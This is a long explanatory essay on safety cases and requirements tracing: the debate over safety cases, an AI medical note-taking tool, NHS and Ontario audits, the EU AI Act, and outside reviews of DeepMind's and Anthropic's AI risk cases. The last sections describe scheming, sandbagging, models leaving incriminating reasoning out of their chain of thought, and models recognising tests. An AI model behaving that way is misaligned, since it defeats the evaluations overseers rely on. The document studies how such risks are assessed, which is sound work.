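Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes a safety case without confirmation bias as extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are more sympathetic to safety cases. They reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

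Wilkinson, reviewing Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, also accepts the point about confirmation bias, but mainly objects to the evidence that safety cases fail in practice. Wilkinson thinks Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod, which had a seriously flawed kind of safety case, and gives too little space to research that found benefits.

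Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim and says that published North Sea data do not support it. Those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory there, so they also cannot show whether safety cases made accidents less common.

The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against safety cases than Leveson's slides suggest. The slides say that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave did call the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", but he blamed the loss on failures by particular organizations and people, and he thought a proper safety case would have prevented it. A regime that lets such poor work go unnoticed still has a serious problem, and this part of Leveson's criticism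 is still valid.

To counter confirmation bias, Wilkinson recommends a strong regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case, as in the British and Australian offshore industries. This is sensible, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser that signed off reports it had not read. A reviewer also needs the time, skill and authority to reject the work, and Wilkinson does argue that regulators in Britain and Australia have had higher status and pay than those in the United States.

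Wilkinson also says that mature regimes already apply most of Leveson's recommendations. The British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to safety cases has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, so the regulator knows about the problem, but the guide doesn't show how often inspectors find it in other safety cases.

Wilkinson wanted Leveson to quote more fully from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and for some companies the work was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a safety case may well feel that it helped, as the Nimrod's team probably would have in 2005.

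Wilkinson also has a stake in the dispute, having worked on the British offshore regime and been the main architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator. That is a reason to check the claims about accident data, which anyone can do, but not to dismiss them.

The 787 is a difficult case for the view that safety cases are the main cause of the problem, because the same blindness appeared when Boeing had to demonstrate compliance with airworthiness standards and the FAA's special conditions. Leveson could fairly reply that the special conditions set goals and let Boeing decide how to meet them, much as a safety case regime does. More prescriptive rules might have required several nail tests at the maximum temperature. But the rule-makers would have needed to know enough about large lithium-ion batteries on airliners, and there was little past experience with them. Wilkinson similarly argues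 that rule-makers could not have kept up with the technology in offshore oil.

Leveson has identified a real weakness, which even Wilkinson accepts, and Wilkinson has shown that the claim about accident rates lacks support. But Leveson has not shown that prescriptive regulation does better, nor has Wilkinson shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so accident statistics may never settle either question. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either.

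A participant in the same mailing-list thread suggested that both sides want strong, adversarial review but disagree over whether an explicit safety argument makes such a review harder. The argument might lead reviewers along the author's line of thought, or it might help them by giving them specific statements to attack, as satisfaction arguments are meant to do. Researchers could test this narrower disagreement with a planted-fault experiment, like the one suggested earlier for trace tables, comparing reviewers who get only the evidence with reviewers who also get the argument.

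Rae and Alexander suggest studying ordinary projects, without waiting for accidents, to see how often safety activities significantly change a design or how people operate it. A developer could start with its own change records. If ten years of hazard reviews have never changed a design, the developer should check whether the reviews could have found a problem, though the designs may have been excellent from the start.

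## Tracing requirements into a deployed AI system

The infusion pump's trace table is useful partly because engineers built each part of the pump for a purpose. The table links R3 to D7, and D7's design document shows that it checks for air every 2 seconds. When a machine-learning model performs the function instead, there is usually no separate part like D7 with a design document to check.

Developers train a model instead of writing out its steps. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output, and training gradually adjusts them until the model does well on a large set of examples. Developers don't assign a function to individual weights, and the same weights are used in many tasks. Researchers can sometimes find a part of a model that influences a particular behaviour, but a developer usually can't point to the part that meets a requirement and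 read how it works.

The developer can still link the requirement to things around the model, such as the training data, a metric (a score for how well the model performs) or a set of test cases. These links record what the developer wanted the model to learn, or how they measured the result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a link can mislead. The developers of a US healthcare model wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A table linking "find the sickest patients" to "predict costs accurately" would have had no gap, and the model could have scored well on that metric.

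Kroll and colleagues also say that many developers have abandoned traditional requirements engineering because they assume machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. The assumption is only partly right. The model has no readable design, but the deployed system also includes ordinary software, written instructions and people who check the output, and a developer can trace requirements to all of these.

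### A note-taking tool that must not invent medications

Suppose a company sells a tool that records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it, and has a language model write a note for the patient's record. One of the tool's requirements, N1, is that a note must not list a medication that nobody mentioned. If a patient says "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, and the note lists "hydralazine", which lowers blood pressure, the tool has violated N1.

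The tool is invented, but the company could plausibly link N1 to five things:

| N1 links to | What the link records | What it would need to count as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data rule | Notes used in training list only drugs that someone mentioned | A check of a random sample of those notes, and a comparison of models trained with and without the rule |
| An instruction | The company tells the model to list only drugs that someone mentioned | Results on the same recordings with and without the instruction |
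| A filter | A program flags any drug in the note that is not in the transcript | The share of planted errors it catches, including misheard names |
| An evaluation set | Notes from 300 test consultations contained no invented drug | Recordings that resemble real use, scoring against the audio, and the same version that doctors use |
| Human review | A doctor approves every note | The share of planted errors that doctors catch on a normal working day |

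The company probably bought its language model from another firm, so the data rule applies only to the examples the company added. Even a model trained on accurate notes can write a false one, because it has learned what notes usually look like. Notes for patients with high blood pressure usually list a drug for it, so the model may list one for a patient who takes none.

The link to the instruction is certainly correct, because the instruction is almost a copy of N1. For the same reason, the link provides very little evidence about whether the model obeys the instruction.

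The filter is the closest thing to D7, since it is ordinary software that a reviewer can read. The reviewer would see that if the speech recognition wrongly outputs "hydralazine", the transcript and the note will agree, and the filter will flag nothing. The filter might also flag a correct note because the patient used a brand name and the model wrote the generic one. Doctors who see many false alarms may start to ignore the filter's warnings.

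A clean result on 300 consultations sounds reassuring, but it leaves room for a fairly high error rate. If the tool invents a drug in a share p of consultations, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The test therefore rules out error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. A tool that writes 100,000 notes a month could still put an invented drug in nearly 1,000 of them. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 consultations without an error. These figures hold only if the test recordings are a random sample of the consultations in which the tool will be used.

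Human review can fail even when a reviewer notices the problem. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in the summer of 2025. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but a summary written by an AI tool called Annie listed Type 2 diabetes and probable angina, along with medications and doses. According to the National Health Service (NHS), a member of staff spotted problems in the draft, got distracted, and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A traceability table could have correctly recorded that a person reviewed the summary, even though the errors remained in the saved version.

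The NHS called this a one-off case of human error. Kroll and colleagues criticize this way of assigning blame because it treats the person at the end of the process as the only thing that failed. They cite earlier research showing that people who supervise automation tend to become complacent.

The company could fairly reply that it relies on all five measures together. Suppose the model invents a drug in 1% of notes, the filter catches 80% of these errors, and doctors catch 70% of the rest. The share of notes that end up with an invented drug would be

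0.01 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0006

or 60 in every 100,000. But the errors that get past the filter are probably harder to spot than average, because many of them are misheard names that sound right. If doctors catch only 30% of those, the figure rises to 140. The company therefore needs to measure how well doctors do on the errors that the filter misses.

Even strong evidence that the tool meets N1 would not show that it is safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts, say that meeting requirements shows that a system has a property only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. N1 falls short on all three. It leaves unclear whether "my blood pressure tablet" counts as mentioning a drug. A tool that never listed any medication would meet it, so the company also needs a requirement against leaving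 drugs out. And a note can list the right drug with the wrong dose, which may be just as dangerous.

### How a link becomes false while the document stays the same

A tracing tool's suspect flags work badly for a language model that another firm runs on its own servers, because that firm can replace the model overnight without anything changing in the note-taking company's table. The link from N1 to the evaluation set will still lead to a report of 300 clean consultations, but the report will describe a model that no longer writes the notes.

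Changed instructions can have the same effect. If a clinic adds a "current medications" heading to its note template, the model may write something under it even when nobody discussed medication, although the company's own instruction remains in place. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users can unintentionally push a tool beyond its intended purpose in this way, and that tools built on language models may acquire unplanned functions.

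A new group of users can make a link false even if the software stays exactly the same. NHS England notes that these tools may work less well with some accents, with people who speak English as a second language, and with people who have speech impairments. Suppose the tool invents a drug in 0.5% of consultations with speakers it handles well and in 3% of the others. If 5% of the people in the evaluation set belong to the second group, the average rate is

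0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.6%

At a clinic where 40% of patients belong to it, the rate is

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 3% = 1.5%

The clinic would see more than twice as many invented drugs as the test report suggests, even though the report would be accurate for the people it covers.

The table could at least record which model, instructions and users each result applies to, so that a reader could see when a result was out of date, though somebody would still have to repeat the tests. NHS England tells hospitals to monitor performance with data they collect independently of the manufacturer. This is good advice because the manufacturer may not know how a particular hospital's patients speak or which templates its doctors have written.

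### Missing safety documents in the NHS

England has unusually explicit rules about safety cases for health software. The manufacturer must follow the standard DCB0129, and each organization that uses the product must apply a second standard, DCB0160, to its own circumstances. Both are legal requirements, and each requires a safety case prepared by a clinician trained in digital safety. A hospital that buys the note-taking tool would need the company's safety case and one of its own.

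For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in February and March 2025 to find out how often these documents exist. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave at least some figures, covering 14,747 deployments of digital products. A product used by ten hospitals counted ten times, because each hospital needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

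| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 17.3% |
| Only the manufacturer's | 8.7% |
| Only the NHS organization's | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because each comes from a slightly different set of replies. The median organization had 25.6% of its products fully covered, somewhat more than the overall share. Thirteen organizations, including one with 50 products, reported both safety cases for everything they used, so full compliance is possible at a reasonable scale.

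These figures count missing records. Some of the missing safety cases may exist in manufacturers' files, since one organization said it neither requested nor recorded DCB0129 documents when it bought software. Organizations also disagreed about which products the rules covered. Some hospital trusts reported only three products and others more than a thousand, so some probably left out products they should have counted. Oskrochi and a co-author sell clinical safety services and would benefit if hospitals did more of this work, but the numbers came from the hospitals. 8fold Governance, a consultancy that responded to the findings, agrees that the NHS applies the standards inconsistently but thinks the debate has focused too much on the scale of non-compliance.

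The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases that existed. They say that some are lightly edited templates, that some organizations have adopted another's safety case without adapting it, and that others did not update theirs after the system changed. This is a direct report from people who work in the field, but it doesn't include a count of the safety cases with these problems. The NHS has no figure either, because the standards have no mechanism for auditing the quality of a safety case.

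Oskrochi and colleagues also did not report AI products separately. Applying their results to note-taking tools is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the same organizations must assess those tools under the same rules.

### Who checks the note-taking tools

On January 16, 2026, NHS England opened a national registry of suppliers of AI note-taking tools. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) says the registry requires suppliers to meet standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection. The registry began with 19 suppliers and now lists 30, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*.

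Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, as its name indicates. NHS England says in its guidance that it carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any supplier. Like a coverage figure, a completion check can show that a safety case is missing but not whether it is correct. According to the registry's page, local NHS organizations are responsible for all assurance.

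This arrangement could work if hospitals read the files. Nobody has published a count of how many do, so it would be wrong to conclude that the files go unread. But in 2025 most deployments had no safety case on record, and a busy hospital may assume that a supplier on a national list has already passed a serious review. The same thing happened with the Boeing 787 battery, where each organization relied on the previous one's conclusion.

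The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, will not examine most of these tools. On July 29, 2026, it confirmed that a tool intended only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device (MHRA, 2026). Clinicians remain responsible for checking what the tool writes. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a summary involves judgments about what matters and can influence treatment.

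Suppliers previously had to register their tools as Class I medical devices to join the registry. Manufacturers generally certify Class I devices themselves, so the old rule did not mean that an outside expert had read the evidence. The more important loss may be the duty of device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, writes that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found tools recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses, though without a rate it's hard to say how common this is.

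### What an audit found in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario provides more direct evidence, because its auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined both the paperwork and the tools. In May 2026 she reported on how the province had chosen the 20 approved vendors from which healthcare providers could buy AI note-taking tools.

According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 11 of the 20 vendors had not submitted the required third-party reports or security certificate. Five had not submitted required assessments of security threats or privacy, and the province approved them anyway. Approval was supposed to depend on these documents, but a doctor who took it as a sign that the file was complete would have been wrong.

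Clinical and technical staff from the provincial health ministry and Ontario Health, a government agency, also tested the tools on simulated conversations. All 20 made at least one kind of error. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. CP24 (2026) reports that most of the tools wrote down a different drug from the one in the conversation, which would violate N1. The government gave note accuracy relatively little weight when it scored the vendors, so a tool could produce inaccurate notes and still score well overall.

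A few simulated conversations can show that a tool makes mistakes, but not how often. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, points out that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that these products change quickly. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, says newer and better systems have appeared since the evaluation. That is very likely true, but approval of an older version isn't evidence about a newer one, even if the newer one is better.

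The audit proves that Ontario approved vendors with incomplete files and that the approved tools made errors. It doesn't show that a vendor filled in a safety document without checking it, because that would require comparing each vendor's accuracy claims with the tests behind them. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* lists a similar recommendation, that the government should check whether vendors' own test results rest on enough cases and represent Ontario's population.

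Another recommendation is for the tools to require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would remind doctors to check the notes and would record who approved each one. But a busy doctor can confirm a note without reading it, just as an engineer can clear suspect flags in bulk. If the confirmations are to count as evidence, someone should occasionally compare confirmed notes with the recordings.

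### Documentation that becomes a ritual

In their passage on traceable processes, Kroll and colleagues explain in general terms why this happens. They consider traceability more useful than transparency because it connects records to a goal and to reviews at particular stages. Software tools keep an exact history of every change to the code, but the reasons for changing a requirement usually end up in informal notes, if anyone writes them down.

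Developers and researchers have proposed standard documents for datasets and models to fill this gap. Kroll and colleagues call documentation a necessary part of a working safety process, but "not a sufficient condition or a talisman that indicates safety processes are functioning properly". In their view, documents help when people use them to work through requirements, decide whether to release a system, monitor it and investigate failures. A team that fills in a model's documentation afterwards to satisfy a rule may be carrying out an expensive ritual. A large pile of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none because it hides the risks.

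Their argument rests mostly on research into past disasters and on studies of how companies respond to regulation in other fields. They don't count how many AI documents are wrong or unread. They acknowledge that whether documentation improves safety is an empirical question, and they find little research on it despite the many competing formats. So their evidence that documentation can become a ritual is direct for other industries but only suggestive for AI.

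The claim that documents are crucial "if and only if" they belong to the organization's own way of working probably goes too far. In both the Ontario and NHS cases, a record helped somebody outside the process that had failed. Ontario's auditor could show that the approvals were unsound partly because the files had visible gaps. The NHS record was marked as Annie's work, so the nurse and the patient could see where the false diagnosis had come from.

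### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this documentation for high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit decisions and education, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date, and use it to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

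An annex to the Act requires the provider to document the system's purpose and version, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, where the training data came from, how people will oversee the system, its risk management, and relevant changes over its lifetime. The provider must also include the metrics, along with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

This would cover nearly every row of the note-taking company's table. Asking for assumptions is especially useful because a link alone omits them. A signature shows who vouches for a test, but the reader still has to judge whether 300 consultations were enough.

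For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider examines its own documentation and declares that the system complies, without an outside review before sale. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment that already applies to those products. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation later. They received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but in practice enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authority.

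The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved them back:

| Who must keep technical documentation | Duty applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 |
| Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | December 2, 2027 |
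| Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards matter for traceability because a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. If a standard requires only that a document exist, a full file will be enough to earn that presumption. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law also lets more companies use a simplified form of the documentation, including those with up to 749 employees that meet certain financial limits. A shorter form could be an improvement if it leaves people more time to check what they write.

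Nobody has had to produce high-risk files under these rules, so we don't yet know how well providers will fill them in or how closely the authorities will read them. A tool that only writes notes probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but one that also suggests treatment could be, as a medical device.

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems for public authorities. A provider that rents its language model from another company would therefore need to notice when the model changes and decide whether the change is significant, which is hard without records of the version it tested.

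## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases

The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish arguments that their models will not cause a catastrophe. These documents cite a test, a staff survey or a safeguard for each claim. A reader learns about as much from the citation alone as from "D7" in the pump's table. Outside reviewers have followed up the citations in a few of these documents.

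In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether the argument would be good enough to justify deploying the model.

### An argument from inability

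DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini has good intentions, which would be much harder. It argued that the model was not capable enough for its intentions to matter. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means acting unnoticed as well as the most skilled humans can. Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in.
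2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind tested Gemini to support the premise that it lacks the abilities. The other premise, that a model would need those abilities to do severe harm, rests on reasoning about the world, and no test of Gemini can support it. If a model could do severe harm without stealth, poor scores on stealth tests would be little evidence that it is safe.

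Six people reviewed the case, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Each first read it alone and wrote down concerns. The team then worked out for itself what system the case described and how such a system could cause harm. Two members checked every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticizing the other's work. The team also wrote counter-cases, or arguments for the opposite conclusion.

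The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. Bloomfield therefore had an interest in showing that the method finds problems, but readers can check most of the findings against DeepMind's paper.

### A label with no threat model behind it

DeepMind's safety case includes the claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It labelled the evidence for the claim about humans "threat modelling and examples".

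Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked example, case study or data in the paper to support this claim. The closest thing was a short paragraph, which they call an intuitive analogy, asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company.

This is the nearest thing in the review to an unchecked cell in a traceability matrix. In one way it is worse than the pump's R3 row, because a reviewer who doubts D7 can at least open its design document, while "threat modelling and examples" names a kind of evidence without pointing to any. Someone skimming the argument would still think the claim had support. DeepMind may have done the analysis and left it out of the paper, but the reviewers had no way to check.

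The reviewers also offered two counterexamples in which faulty software caused major losses without any stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Of the two incidents, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe financial harm. DeepMind's claim as worded is not limited to deliberate sabotage, though DeepMind could answer that it meant only sabotage and that both incidents were accidents. Even then, it would be odd if people could do more damage by mistake than on purpose.

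The support for the claim about situational awareness has a different flaw. DeepMind labelled it "expert consensus" and cited two works. Both exist and discuss the subject, but according to Barrett and colleagues, they show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. In a traceability matrix, this would be a link to a relevant item that does not satisfy the requirement.

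### Why the same tests earned two ratings

The tests were actually run, and the reviewers found that they gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

To reach these ratings, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false, as in the earlier calculation about full matrices. Some invented numbers show how one set of results can support two claims so differently. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that the model lacks the ability, and that a model without it fails the tests 98% of the time. A model that could reliably do this kind of task might still fail through bad luck, say 15% of the time. After a failure, the reader's confidence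 that the model can't do such tasks should be

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.15) ≈ 0.94

A model that has the ability in real use could fail the tests for more reasons. The tasks may be too narrow, or the model may do better with the tools and accumulated information it has at work. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. If such a model fails half the time, the same results should raise the reader's confidence only to

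(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.82

Barrett and colleagues did not publish their own probability estimates, because these would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for their own understanding but its output not directly useful. Their ratings are best read as two people's careful opinion.

### What can be said for DeepMind

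The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They also considered the safety case unusually explicit about its own possible weaknesses. This openness is part of why they found so much to criticize, since reviewers can't discover a missing threat model in a document that doesn't say what its evidence is.

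The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision and found a lot missing. In the paper, DeepMind did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards. It also did not specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or under what supervision. It listed doubts about its own argument but did not estimate how serious they were.

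Several of these gaps would be normal in a research paper. The empty label would be a fault in either kind of document.

The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. With closer contact, the reviewers could have asked for the missing analysis instead of spending time on their own version. Some of what they call missing may exist inside Google.

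Bloomfield and Rushby had already worried in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that AI safety frameworks define the system too narrowly and do not explain well enough which risks are tolerable.

Even a sound version of this safety case would not stay valid for long. It depends on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth, but developers are working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because they are useful in products. The maker of an infusion pump, by contrast, has no commercial reason to let more air into the line. Barrett and colleagues think a safety case like this one should specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

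### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed three risk assessments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and got much better access. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

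METR published its assessments in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, but was less and less satisfied with the support for it:

| Review | Conclusion that METR accepted | What METR found under-supported |
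| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | That bad motives would show up in the model's written reasoning, and that the tests work even if the model recognizes them as tests |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | That the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and that its abilities have the limits Anthropic described |
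| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The conclusion itself, if a reader had only Anthropic's evidence |

In May, METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the safety case. Its own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. A system with a weak safety case may still be safe, but readers need other evidence to be confident of that, and there may be none for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

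For the sabotage reviews, METR read the unredacted reports and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. In March it also got answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR settle some doubts quickly. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. METR learned privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those tasks. Barrett's team could not have learned either fact from a published document.

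As a condition of access, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review entirely. METR disclosed this and wants future agreements to limit the company to removing confidential details. When a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it is willing to release, though Anthropic did release one in which its evidence was judged inadequate.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

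### Two answers that changed when somebody asked

Two episodes in these reviews look a lot like the pump's unchecked table.

In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or reject each one with a brief explanation. Several of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less useful as evidence. Anthropic initially answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

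Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Whoever wrote it probably put down what they believed, which is all a checklist requires, and nobody checked until they were asked for details.

In the other episode, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

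In its March review, METR wrote that all five people had changed their answers to no. While working on the May review, it learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the person still had not answered no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

A blank survey answer had been treated as a "no", and METR, an outside reviewer with unusually good access, had repeated the error. It was discovered only when METR examined the same survey again for its next review.

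METR had more serious objections to the survey than the miscount. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. This resembles the double dipping that Rae and Alexander described, in which a team repeats a test only when it dislikes the result. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

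A gap in a safeguard can also go unnoticed for a long time if no one checks the safeguard. A blog post on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. When Anthropic found the gap, it retroactively gave a worse rating to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The original rating had apparently relied on protection that was partly missing.

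### Bad records or weak evidence

Most of the faults the reviewers found differ in kind from these episodes, which invite comparison with a traceability matrix. METR's ratings allow a rough count. For each major claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported the claim. It called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without overturning the report's conclusion.

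| Review | Claims with a significant issue in the reasoning | Claims with a significant issue in the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 15 |
| March 2026 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
| May 2026, assuming Anthropic makes the expected corrections | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

By 2026 the problems reviewers found were almost entirely in the reasoning. METR could see what Anthropic had done but objected that the work didn't prove enough. The citation for DeepMind's results likewise leads to real tests with published tasks, but it is unclear how far the results apply outside those tasks.

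The zeros are only partly reassuring. METR chose which claims to rate, and some of them overlap. A good rating for information means the evidence was clearly explained, not that METR had checked it against the original data. In the October review, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power it had used, and managed to interview only one employee to cross-check the checklist. The March review found no significant problem with the information behind any claim, although one of its sources was the miscounted survey.

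One person can fix an empty label or a miscounted answer in an afternoon by opening the file, but better record-keeping would not help when the model may recognize a test as a test. That problem requires new experiments, and sometimes methods that researchers don't have yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

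The pump's test T12 has both kinds of fault, because nobody checked the link and the test measured the alarm instead of the motor. The pump's developer could quickly write a better test, since people can directly observe whether a motor has stopped, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether a model would scheme.

### Safety cases written at the end

Outside reviewers also criticize AI developers for starting their safety cases too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the research on safety cases for the most capable models in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and found that researchers mostly treat a safety case as a justification written after development, when the company is deciding whether to release the model. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers are supposed to start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

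Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and flight tests without a crash are only part of the safety case. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has only that part. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believes, as happened with the Nimrod.

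They also found a published argument template that links a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument in between. Like a bare trace link, this omits the reasoning, even though the document's purpose is to supply it.

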